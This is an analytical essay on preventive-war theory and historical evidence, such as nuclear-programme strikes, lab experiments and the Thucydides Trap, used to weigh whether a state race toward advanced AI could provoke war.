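The two states in this example know how much damage a war would do, but an analyst watching them probably does not. Suppose the analyst considers every value of *c* from 0 to 5 equally likely, where 5 means damage worth five times the stake. The chance that *c* is below 0.05 is then 1%, and the chance that it is below 0.5 is 10%. These are probabilities of war given that the power shift is coming.

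Another analyst might think a war between nuclear powers could do damage worth up to fifty times the stake, and consider every value in that range equally likely. The chance of war then falls to 0.1% for the smaller shift and 1% for the larger. These estimates are a tenth of the first analyst's, but both analysts conclude that the larger shift makes war ten times as likely as the smaller one. Since there is little evidence about how much damage a war over AI would do, the absolute probability could be almost arbitrary even if the ratio were well founded.

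However, the ratio stays at ten only because both ranges begin at zero. If war must cost at least 0.2, the smaller shift can never cause one, because its threshold is 0.05. The larger shift still causes war when the cost is between 0.2 and 0.5, which is 6.3% of the range from 0.2 to 5. The ratio is then undefined, because the smaller shift's chance of causing war is zero. If the minimum cost is 0.025, both chances are above zero, but the ratio nearly doubles to 19.

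| Assumptions | Chance of war after a fall to 0.55 | Chance of war after a fall to 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from 0 to 5 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Cost from 0 to 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Cost from 0.025 to 5 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 19 |
| Cost from 0.2 to 5 | 0 | 6.3% | undefined |
| Cost from 0 to 5, discount factor 0.95 | 11% | 11% | 1 |
| Cost from 0 to 5, discount factor 0.85 | 0 | 9% | undefined |
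| Cost from 0 to 5, declining state keeps the later gains from peace | 0.05% | 2.4% | 46 |

The ratio is even more sensitive to the discount factor, which partly reflects how soon the shift will arrive. For a government that values each year about 5% less than the one before, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a shift one year away, 0.9 to a shift about two years away and 0.85 to a shift about three years away. At 0.95, the rival has so little time to make concessions that even the smaller fall leads to war whenever the cost is below 0.55, the same threshold as for the larger fall. At 0.85, the smaller fall never leads to war.

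So far, the rising state has left the declining state with only what the declining state could win by force after the shift. The last row assumes instead that the rising state keeps only what it could win by force itself and leaves the benefits of peace to the declining state, which then gains much more by waiting. With equal costs on both sides, the thresholds fall to about 0.003 and 0.12. Powell's condition allows for promises this generous, which is why it requires larger shifts than the worked example does.

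Throughout the table, the larger fall is at least as likely to cause war as the smaller one. This ranking is more robust than the ratio, but it still assumes that the cost of war has the same range in both cases. If the cost ranged from 0 to 5 for the smaller fall and from 0 to 100 for the larger one, the chance of war would be 1% for the smaller fall and 0.5% for the larger, reversing the ranking. Burdette and Demelash's comparison faces this difficulty because a state defending its own monopoly on AGI and a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one would probably face different costs of attacking. Ranking the two motives therefore requires a judgement about those costs as well as about the size of the power shifts.

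### When the shift comes from a new weapon

In the worked example, everyone knows when the shift will happen, but new technologies seldom arrive on schedule. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models states that each have some chance of acquiring a new weapon in each period. It finds that a state with a monopoly on the weapon is more likely to attack when the shift it expects is large, likely and durable.

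Under their condition for war, whether a state attacks depends on both the size and the likelihood of the expected shift in power. Suppose a state would have a 90% chance of winning a war while it alone had the weapon, and a 50% chance once its rival had it too. If war would cost each side 0.05 of the stake per period and the discount factor is 0.9, the state attacks only if the rival has more than about a 5.6% chance of acquiring the weapon in each period. At a cost of 0.15 each, that threshold rises to 28%. At 0.2 each, the combined cost equals the 40-point shift, and the state would not attack even if it were certain that the rival was about to acquire the weapon.

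War can also begin before either state has the weapon, because the state less likely to get it first may attack. That state has more reason to attack if it expects another war later, since it then gains less by waiting. Once both states have the weapon, the basic model predicts peace.

Bas and Coe found that war can come before a state gains a monopoly, while it holds one, at both stages or at neither. Which of these happens depends on how likely each state is to succeed, how large the advantage would be and how much harm a war would do. The theory by itself therefore does not support Burdette and Demelash's ranking of whether a state would sooner fight to preserve a monopoly or to prevent one, or the opposite ranking.

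Bas and Coe give a historical example of each kind. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, the northern Maori tribes were the first to get muskets from European traders. They attacked tribes that had none, in wars that by some estimates reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes were trying to act before their advantage disappeared. But muskets also made conquest easier, so the tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly permanently.

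Bas and Coe's example of a war before either side had the weapon is the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel was much closer than Egypt to building a nuclear bomb, which gave Egypt a reason for a preventive attack. On one account, Israel interpreted Egyptian troop movements into Sinai as preparation for such an attack and struck first. If so, Egypt's motive for prevention led Israel to attack pre-emptively. Bas and Coe acknowledge that historians dispute how much the nuclear programme mattered.

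The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its own nuclear monopoly, although President Truman wrote a note to himself in 1946 about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Some historians argue that a war would have demanded too much of the United States, which had demobilised most of its forces and had few bombs. Others point to moral objections. Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders may also have thought they could safely wait, because US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by about 1953. The first test came in 1949. In their model, it often makes sense to delay war until the rival is close to success, which gives the rival a chance to succeed earlier than expected. Bas and Coe accept that they cannot tell from their model which explanation is right. The peace of 1945 to 1949 may therefore mean that a preventive war was never likely, or that the dangerous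 years would have come just before 1953.

States act on the shifts in power they expect, which may differ from the ones that occur. A large shift that no one expected may pass peacefully, and a state may start a war over a shift that was never going to happen. Anyone testing the theory against past changes in power has to allow for both cases.

### When a rival can see the shift coming

Bas and Coe treat the arrival of a weapon as a matter of chance, but states usually have to decide to build one. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument he developed with Alexandre Debs. They argue that economic growth seldom shifts power quickly enough to cause a preventive war, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment. If rivals can see the investment, they will attack before it shifts power. Expecting this, the state does not invest, and there is no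 war. A preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether a state is investing.

In an invented example, a state would gain 2 by completing a secret weapon and lose 8 if a rival discovered the programme and attacked. The programme is worth starting only if the chance of keeping it hidden is above 80%. The rival has to decide whether to attack on suspicion, which is the same choice the worried state faces in Patell and Guest's model. If the rival would lose 10 from the completed weapon and 3 from an attack, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that a hidden programme exists is above 30%.

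If better weapons reduced the cost of the attack from 3 to 1, the threshold would fall to 10%, and more of the rival's targets would be innocent. This probably explains Debs and Monteiro's surprising conclusion that states are more likely to launch preventive wars against countries that are not arming when such wars are more effective. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that did not exist. The political scientist David Lake objected, in a passage quoted below Kocher's article *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that the Bush administration was absolutely convinced, rather than uncertain, that Iraq was developing such weapons. But the administration could be both convinced and wrong only if the evidence was poor.

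Kocher thought the argument should ease fears of an American preventive war against China. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, and the most threatening step that remained, building a navy able to operate worldwide, would take decades and be easy to see. Advanced AI could be a faster and less observable route to military power. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what the systems inside it can do.

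More transparency could make war more or less likely, depending on what a state's rivals do not know. If they are unsure whether the state has a programme, openness can deter it from pursuing one and clear it of suspicion if it has none. If they know about the programme but not how close it is to success, Bas and Coe's model suggests that openness can be dangerous, because it shows them when to strike. The race between the United States and China looks more like the second case, since neither side doubts that the other is developing advanced AI. In the model, though, a state never gives up its programme for fear of attack, whereas in reality it might.

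### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that a rising state facing the commitment problem can give up some of its future power as well as make promises. He added this option to a two-period bargaining model in which states negotiate over territory and over the resources that decide who would win a war. In this model, war never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. For example, if a rising state scraps its new battleships, its rival does not have to trust a promise not to use them.

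States have often made such deals. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, which was on course to overtake Britain at sea, scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Such deals do not always last. Japan, which also signed the treaty, renounced it in 1934 and attacked the United States seven years later.

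Chadefaux thinks that these bargains are much more common than the record suggests, because states often hold back without any negotiation when they expect an arms build-up to alarm their rivals. If he is right, the shifts that historians can observe are disproportionately the ones that seemed safe enough to go ahead. The historical record could therefore make power shifts look less dangerous than they would be if no state held back.

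He also explains when bargaining over power can fail. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come in large units, so a state may have to concede either too little to reassure its rival or so much that it endangers itself. Knowledge and experience are hard to give up, but he thinks this matters less than it seems because a state also needs material resources to use them. Bas and Coe add that an agreement not to acquire a weapon is of little use if neither side can detect cheating.

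For AI, the most serious obstacle to bargaining may be that the same resource often brings both wealth and power. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can then break down because the concession that would satisfy the declining state would require the rising state to give up too much else. He suggests that China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A government that expected advanced AI to transform its economy would face a similar problem, because it could not give up the military advantage without also giving up some of the growth.

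## How much past power shifts raised the risk

To measure how much an expected power shift raises the risk of war, a researcher has to compare pairs of states that expected a shift with similar pairs that did not. Figures on armies and military spending go back two centuries, but nobody kept a record of what leaders expected. States' later power is a poor substitute for those expectations, partly because war changes it. If a declining state attacks its rival and wins, the rival ends up weak, and the figures don't show the rise that the declining state feared.

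In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model that predicts a state's future power and used its predictions as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the commitment-problem theory, but the abstract gives the direction of the effect without its size, so it can support a ranking but not a risk ratio. A model fitted to past changes in power also probably captures expectations about economic growth better than expectations about a weapon not yet built.

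Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, classed about 29% of 79 major wars as pre-emptive or preventive. That share alone does not give a risk ratio, because it leaves out how common such fears were among states that stayed at peace. Suppose that none of these wars would have happened without the fear of a rival's rise or imminent attack. If 20% of pairs of states had such a fear at any one time, those pairs would have been about three times as likely to fight as other pairs. If only 5% had it, they would have been about nine times as likely.

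### Preventive war in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding who faces a power shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had 470 students in Nanjing play a bargaining game for money. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens, and then another 10. At each stage, the rising player proposes a split, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, ends the game and gives all 20 tokens to the winner of a lottery. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning at the first stage and a 30% chance at the second.

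Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens at the first stage and has no reason to offer any at the second once the declining player has accepted, so in theory the declining player should always fight. If the initial chance of winning is 70% instead, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player can offer enough to prevent it.

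| Version of the game | Prediction | Share of games with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: chance of winning falls from 80% to 30%, fighting costs 5 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player must keep its promise for the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet 20 times | War | 37.4% |
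| Fighting costs 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 | War | 71.8% |

The larger shift made war about 1.4 times as likely as the smaller one, a far weaker effect than the jump from 0 to 100% that the theory predicts. The effect was weaker partly because many rising players offered too little to prevent a war even when they could have. When rising players offered all 10 tokens at the first stage, war occurred in 46.8% of cases with the larger shift and 25.1% with the smaller one, a ratio of 1.9.

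Binding promises had a modest effect for a similar reason. The rising player needed to promise 11 tokens in total to make peace worthwhile for the other player, but promised less than that in 42% of games. Promises that players could break had no detectable effect, but free conversation halved the share of wars, mostly because players used it to agree on an even split. The cost of fighting had the largest effect. At a cost of 9, preventive wars had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

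Because the computer assigned roles and matched players at random, old grudges cannot explain the differences between treatments. But the stakes were low. The students earned about $10 each, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The ratios also come from a game in which war was common. Because 41% of games ended in war even after the smaller shift, a larger shift could at most multiply the risk by 2.4. The same change in incentives might multiply a yearly risk of 1% by much more than that, or by less. The experiment is better evidence that costs and communication matter than for any particular ratio.

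### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the nearest technological precedent for advanced AI, since a first bomb can quickly change the balance of power between two states. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes these and later cases one by one.

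Most of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, so they are weak evidence about whether a nuclear programme causes a war. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

Fuhrmann describes seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other outside an existing war, while the other had no nuclear arsenal, but held back: the United States against China in the early 1960s, Egypt against Israel in 1967, the Soviet Union against South Africa in the 1970s, India against Pakistan in the 1980s, Pakistan against India in 1984, South Korea against North Korea in 1991, and the United States against North Korea in 1994. India probably came closest, since Indira Gandhi approved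 a strike and called it off at the last minute. Up to 2007, only Israel, the United States and Britain had attacked outside a war. If Britain's part in the 1998 strikes on Iraq counts as a separate pair, attacks took place in four of the eleven pairs in which a state attacked or seriously considered it. The true share is probably lower, because governments can keep an abandoned plan secret more easily than an air raid.

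| Attack outside an existing war | Did it become a war? |
|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, 1981 | No |
| United States on an Iraqi enrichment plant, 1993 | No |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | No |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | No |
| Israel on Iran, October 2024 | No |
| Israel, then the United States, on Iran, June 2025 | Doubtful |
| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Yes |

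The early attacks killed few people. The Osiraq raid, the best known of them, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In October 2024 Israel struck about twenty locations in Iran in response to Iranian strikes on Israel. The Israeli strikes killed five people and, according to American and Israeli officials, destroyed a nuclear weapons research facility. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The fighting lasted twelve days. Many of the dead were civilians, whose deaths do not count toward the usual threshold for a war, so it is unclear whether the fighting met it.

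The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. This time the fighting lasted just over 15 weeks before a preliminary peace deal, according to The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). After two weeks, NPR's *These are the casualties and cost of the war in Iran* (2026) listed more than 1,200 Iranian civilians and at least 13 American service members killed. Estimates of Iran's military losses vary widely. HNGN's *Casualties Mount in 2026 U.S.-Iran War* (2026) cites a human rights group's count from late March of 3,389 people killed in Iran, including 1,527 civilians. If most of the others were soldiers, the war had passed 1,000 battle deaths within a month. Global News' *U.S. strikes Iran over troop deaths as campaign against Tehran continues* (2026) reported that by July the peace deal had collapsed and American strikes had resumed. American casualties were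 still rising in September, according to Turse's *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran Since the Conclusion of Operation* (2026).

One of the seven attacks therefore became a war, and a second may have, so the rate is between 14 and 29%. An analyst working in 2023 would have found no wars among the attacks up to then. The seven are not independent, since three hit Iraq, and three hit Iran within a span of sixteen months. The nuclear programme was also not the only motive in 2026, when the first targets included missile sites and Iran's leaders. Other coding choices matter just as much. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime attacks up to that point, Osiraq and Syria, presumably because it treated the strikes of 1993 and 1998 as part of the conflict left over from the Gulf War. A list of strikes on nuclear sites also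 leaves out the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the same article, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied. States had seldom attacked another state's nuclear programme unless the two had already fought, and neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought that Iran's facilities were too dispersed for an attack to achieve much. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran more than once. The forecast may still have been reasonable in 2012, but it relied partly on the absence of earlier fighting, so it needed updating once Iran and Israel began striking each other directly in 2024.

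Their statistical work found little sign that fear of retaliation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. But in Fuhrmann's own case histories, American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. The data also cover targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show how a government would treat a target that could destroy its cities. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Soviet leaders considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osiraq raid. In Fuhrmann's account, Iraq was the only state that attacked a nuclear-armed country's programme, when it fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed.

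Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, gives a figure that seems closer to the ratio an analyst needs. He studied pairs of rivals in which one was pursuing nuclear weapons, and asked whether preventive conflict was more likely when the other started out much stronger. His poster on the research reports 113 such cases. The estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16% for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq and 37% for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq, a ratio of 2.3.

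However, both sides of this comparison involve an expected power shift, so the ratio measures how much more dangerous a shift is between unequal rivals, not how much the shift itself adds. The outcome is also preventive conflict, which is so common in these data that it is probably a broader category than war. Schub dates the Egypt–Iraq case from 1976 to 2002, so if the 16% covers all 27 years, the risk is only about 0.6% a year.

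Schub explains the result by arguing that a much stronger state suffers less in a war and is more certain of winning, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make it attack. He considers this reassuring for the United States and China, which are closer to equal. His finding would be less reassuring if one of them gained a monopoly on a decisive military technology, because that state would then be much stronger while the other was still trying to catch up.

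### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known figure about power shifts comes from the political scientist Graham Allison's 2017 book on the "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. According to Abbink and colleagues, Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. Allison insists that war between the United States and China is not inevitable, though it is easy to read his figure as a 75% chance of one.

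The 75% depends on which cases are on the list. Historians write much more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that faded away. Suppose there were 40 such challenges, of which 12 led to war, and a list included all 12 but only four of the peaceful ones. The share ending in war would be 75% on the list, but the true share would be 30%. Kim and Morrow (1992) give a reason to expect many peaceful cases. If everyone can see a state rising, others should gradually grant its demands as it grows stronger, so that its grievances never build up into a major war. Such transitions would rarely appear in a history of great rivalries.

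The boundaries between cases are also unclear. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, pointed out that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and then fought that empire in 1914. Allison counts this as one case that ended in war, but someone else could add a peaceful case, for a total of 12 wars in 17 cases. Recoding one case changes the share only slightly, but the choice of period matters far more, because Allison's only two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe after 1990, both stayed peaceful.

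Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, there are so few that the true share ending in war could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. The share also covers rivalries that lasted decades. If each lasted fifty years at a steady risk, a 75% chance of war over the whole rivalry would be only a 24% chance over ten years.

Most importantly, Allison's figure has no comparison group. If pairs of great powers with no change in their ranking had gone to war 60% of the time over equally long periods, a challenger's rise would have multiplied the risk by only 1.25. Besides his nuclear cases, Schub studied 16 shifts in capability among major powers and concluded that transitions between near-equals need not be especially dangerous.

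### Applying a past ratio to a new case

Even if a careful study found that war was several times as likely when a state expected its rival to overtake it, existing hostility could explain the whole result. Suppose hostile pairs of states have a 1% chance of war each year, other pairs have a 0.05% chance, and power shifts have no effect. States arm mainly against their enemies, so 80% of the pairs facing a power shift are hostile, compared with 10% of the rest. The average risk is then 0.81% for pairs facing a shift and 0.145% for the others, which is 5.6 times as high solely because more of the pairs facing a shift are hostile.

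The nuclear record suggests that hostility matters a great deal. Fuhrmann notes that Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear facilities, although Algeria was unfriendly and may have wanted a bomb. He thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. Researchers can account for hostility by comparing pairs of states with similar histories of conflict, but this may also remove part of the effect of a power shift, since the expected shift might have caused some of the earlier clashes. If an analyst's baseline already comes from rivals such as the United States and China, multiplying it by a ratio that includes the effect of hostility counts the hostility twice.

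Schub also warns that expected power shifts are not randomly assigned. If states often avoid the most provocative shifts, as Chadefaux thinks, the measured ratio is too low. Hostility biases the ratio in the opposite direction, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

Because wars and attacks are rare, the estimates are also very imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) report a coefficient of 2.845 for a history of violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team reran the model on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but doesn't make the estimate more precise. If these numbers come from a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, a violent history multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 124. The result is statistically significant, but the effect could be modest or enormous.

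The hardest problem is that the shift people fear from AI may be much larger than anything in the data. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic power shifts as exceedingly rare, so most measured effects come from small or gradual ones. Extending the trend to larger shifts assumes a smooth curve, which theory gives no reason to expect. For example, if every ten points added to a rival's chance of winning multiplied the risk of war by 1.5, a shift of fifty points would multiply it by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. In Powell's model, however, a shift has no effect until it exceeds the gains from peace, and then it causes war. Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, similarly thinks that limited shifts provoke attacks mostly when they take a rival across a threshold such as getting nuclear weapons. If so, a study of small shifts could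 find almost no effect even though a large one would be very dangerous.

A war between nuclear powers would also be far more destructive than most of the wars in the data, which could make the ratio much smaller. In Abbink and colleagues' game, nearly doubling the cost of fighting cut the share of preventive wars by more than half, while reducing the power shift by ten points cut it by about a quarter. A decisive technology might increase the shift and, if it let one side avoid retaliation, also reduce the damage that side would expect from fighting. No historical study has measured that combination, so an analyst who borrows a ratio of 2 or 3 from past conflicts is guessing that these differences roughly cancel out.

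## Competing estimates for a race to advanced AI

No past rate of war clearly applies to advanced AI, so estimates of whether the race to build it will cause a war depend mostly on argument, and hardly anyone making these arguments gives a number. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Both groups accept that a state has a reason to attack if it expects a rival's AI to leave it at the rival's mercy. They disagree about how likely leaders are to be in that position and to act on it.

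### How the RAND study reaches its judgement

Burdette and Demelash ask how governments would react if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Their framework, as quoted in Clark's newsletter, has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how inevitable leaders consider conflict with the rival.

On the first variable, they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the leading state's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

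The effectiveness of an attack depends partly on how a rival builds its AI. If developing AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might set the rival back a long way. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites. The main danger for the attacker is escalation, since a general war could bring about the ruin it wanted to avoid. Whether conflict seems inevitable also matters, because a government would have little reason to strike unless it expected its rival to attack once stronger or to make intolerable demands.

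Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to preventive war, and judge that the probability of war is low. This fits the framework, in which an attack is likely only when all four variables favor it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each variable has a 30% chance of favoring an attack. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.8%. But they are probably not independent. A leader who believes that AGI will be decisive may also be more willing to accept heavy losses to stop it and to assume the worst about the rival. If one variable favoring an attack raises the chance that each of the others does to 60%, the chance that all four do is 6.5%. Some readers would call both figures low, though the second is eight times the first.

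The same variables give some support to the ranking, in which a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that has AGI knows what its AGI can do, whereas a state trying to stop the first AGI has to act on a forecast that its own advisers may dispute. The state with AGI may also have better intelligence and cyberweapons, and less to fear from retaliation.

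However, that state has less at stake. If its rival catches up, the two are roughly level again, while a state that lets its rival reach AGI alone could end up helpless. A monopolist might also get what it wants through threats alone. A more decisive technology strengthens the arguments on both sides, so the ranking probably depends on whether AGI would protect its owner from retaliation.

### A chain of four links

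For the race to cause a preventive war, leaders must believe that a rival will gain an advantage they cannot accept, and that they could stop it by force with tolerable losses. They must then attack, and the attack must become a war. The probability of war by this route is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The table shows estimates from two hypothetical analysts.

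| Link | Sceptical analyst | Worried analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe an unacceptable advantage is coming | 30% | 80% |
| They believe force would stop it | 20% | 60% |
| They attack | 10% | 50% |
| The attack becomes a war | 25% | 50% |
| All four | 0.15% | 12% |

The two never differ by more than a factor of five on any link, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 80. Real authors tend to argue at length about one or two links and say little about the rest, which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

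### Whether leaders will expect a decisive advantage

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains several incompatible views of the danger. One contributor, Fearon, whose theory of war rests partly on the commitment problem, thinks AGI will not give anyone a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

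To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Fearon cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must all go right and nobody can test the whole operation. Suppose there are 200 targets and each attack succeeds or fails independently. If each attack has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 200 targets is about 13%, but at 99.9% it is about 82%. An attacker would need hundreds of realistic tests to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one.

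He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder, because the rival can respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into the defender's cities in advance. He admits his argument would fail if AGI could control people's minds. But he thinks if analysts can assume any ability they like, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, and there is nothing left to discuss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

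Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not agree with him. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can actually do. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that preventive and pre-emptive conflict over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers understand how hard decisive victories will remain.

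The evidence about leaders' beliefs is mixed. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They also quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and a US congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. These statements show that some American officials think the race matters a great deal, but those officials may not expect AGI to let one state disarm another.

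The Chinese government will probably follow American progress closely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to hide their technical progress from Chinese spies. If so, China's beliefs about American superintelligence should be fairly accurate. But IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop it first, because they expect to copy the technology and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to steal from American laboratories, so bombing them would be counterproductive.

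Leaders can also be worried without being sure. Patell and Guest write that America's adversaries may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten their survival. If an adversary thinks each of these is 50% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. At 70% each, it is 34%. A state with a 25% threshold for attacking, as in the earlier example of Patell and Guest's model, would wait in the first case and attack in the second. Adversaries might also expect an American advantage to be temporary, which would give them another reason to wait.

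Delaney is more pessimistic. He thinks the commitment problem could give the rivals of a country nearing superintelligence a strong self-interested reason to go to war. He concludes that a war caused by AI is more likely than he had previously thought, but does not say how likely.

### Whether force would stop it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states have many ways to disrupt a rival's AI project, from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. In their view, no state dares to bid openly for AI dominance because its rivals would cripple the project. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

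*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes this on practical grounds, arguing that there are too many targets, that intelligence about them is too poor, and that no clear threshold marks when a rival's project becomes intolerable. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and cite Peter Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney therefore seems to think that states would have a strong motive to attack but a poor chance of succeeding. However, the risk of war depends on the attacker's own opinion of its chances, and many past attackers have been overconfident.

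Mueller points out that a state has little reason to forgo an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will almost certainly fail, and that some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little. Suppose an operation costs the attacker the equivalent of $1 billion, including the expected cost of being caught, and has a 2% chance of averting a $100 billion loss. Its expected benefit is $2 billion, twice its cost, so a government that reasons this way will try it. Doubts about whether sabotage works are therefore a stronger reason to expect states to forgo missile strikes than to forgo hacking, which costs less.

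### Whether they would attack, and whether war would follow

The high estimate attributed to Hendrycks and his co-authors applies only if a state bids for dominance. If the threat of sabotage works, few states will make such a bid. For example, if rivals have an 80% chance of sabotaging a bid, and this reduces the chance of a bid to 5%, the overall chance of sabotage is 4%. If rivals instead had only a 10% chance of sabotaging a bid, and this made a bid 60% likely, the overall chance would be 6%. So someone who thinks sabotage is a very likely response to a bid can still expect less sabotage overall than someone who thinks it is an unlikely response.

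Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Yet they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The first and third links are therefore hard to separate, because the evidence that would convince leaders of the danger would also make them more willing to attack.

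Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the temptation to strike could become overwhelming even when a state has incomplete information. The superpowers had years to develop deterrence, hotlines and regular contacts between their armed forces, but he warns that the strategic situation with AI could change within weeks or months. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

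Mueller expects deterrence to work about as well for AI as it has for other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because the costs are obvious. Limited or covert attacks are harder, particularly when the victim cannot prove who was responsible. He also accepts that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race might feel as Japan's did in 1941, when desperation led them into a disastrous war.

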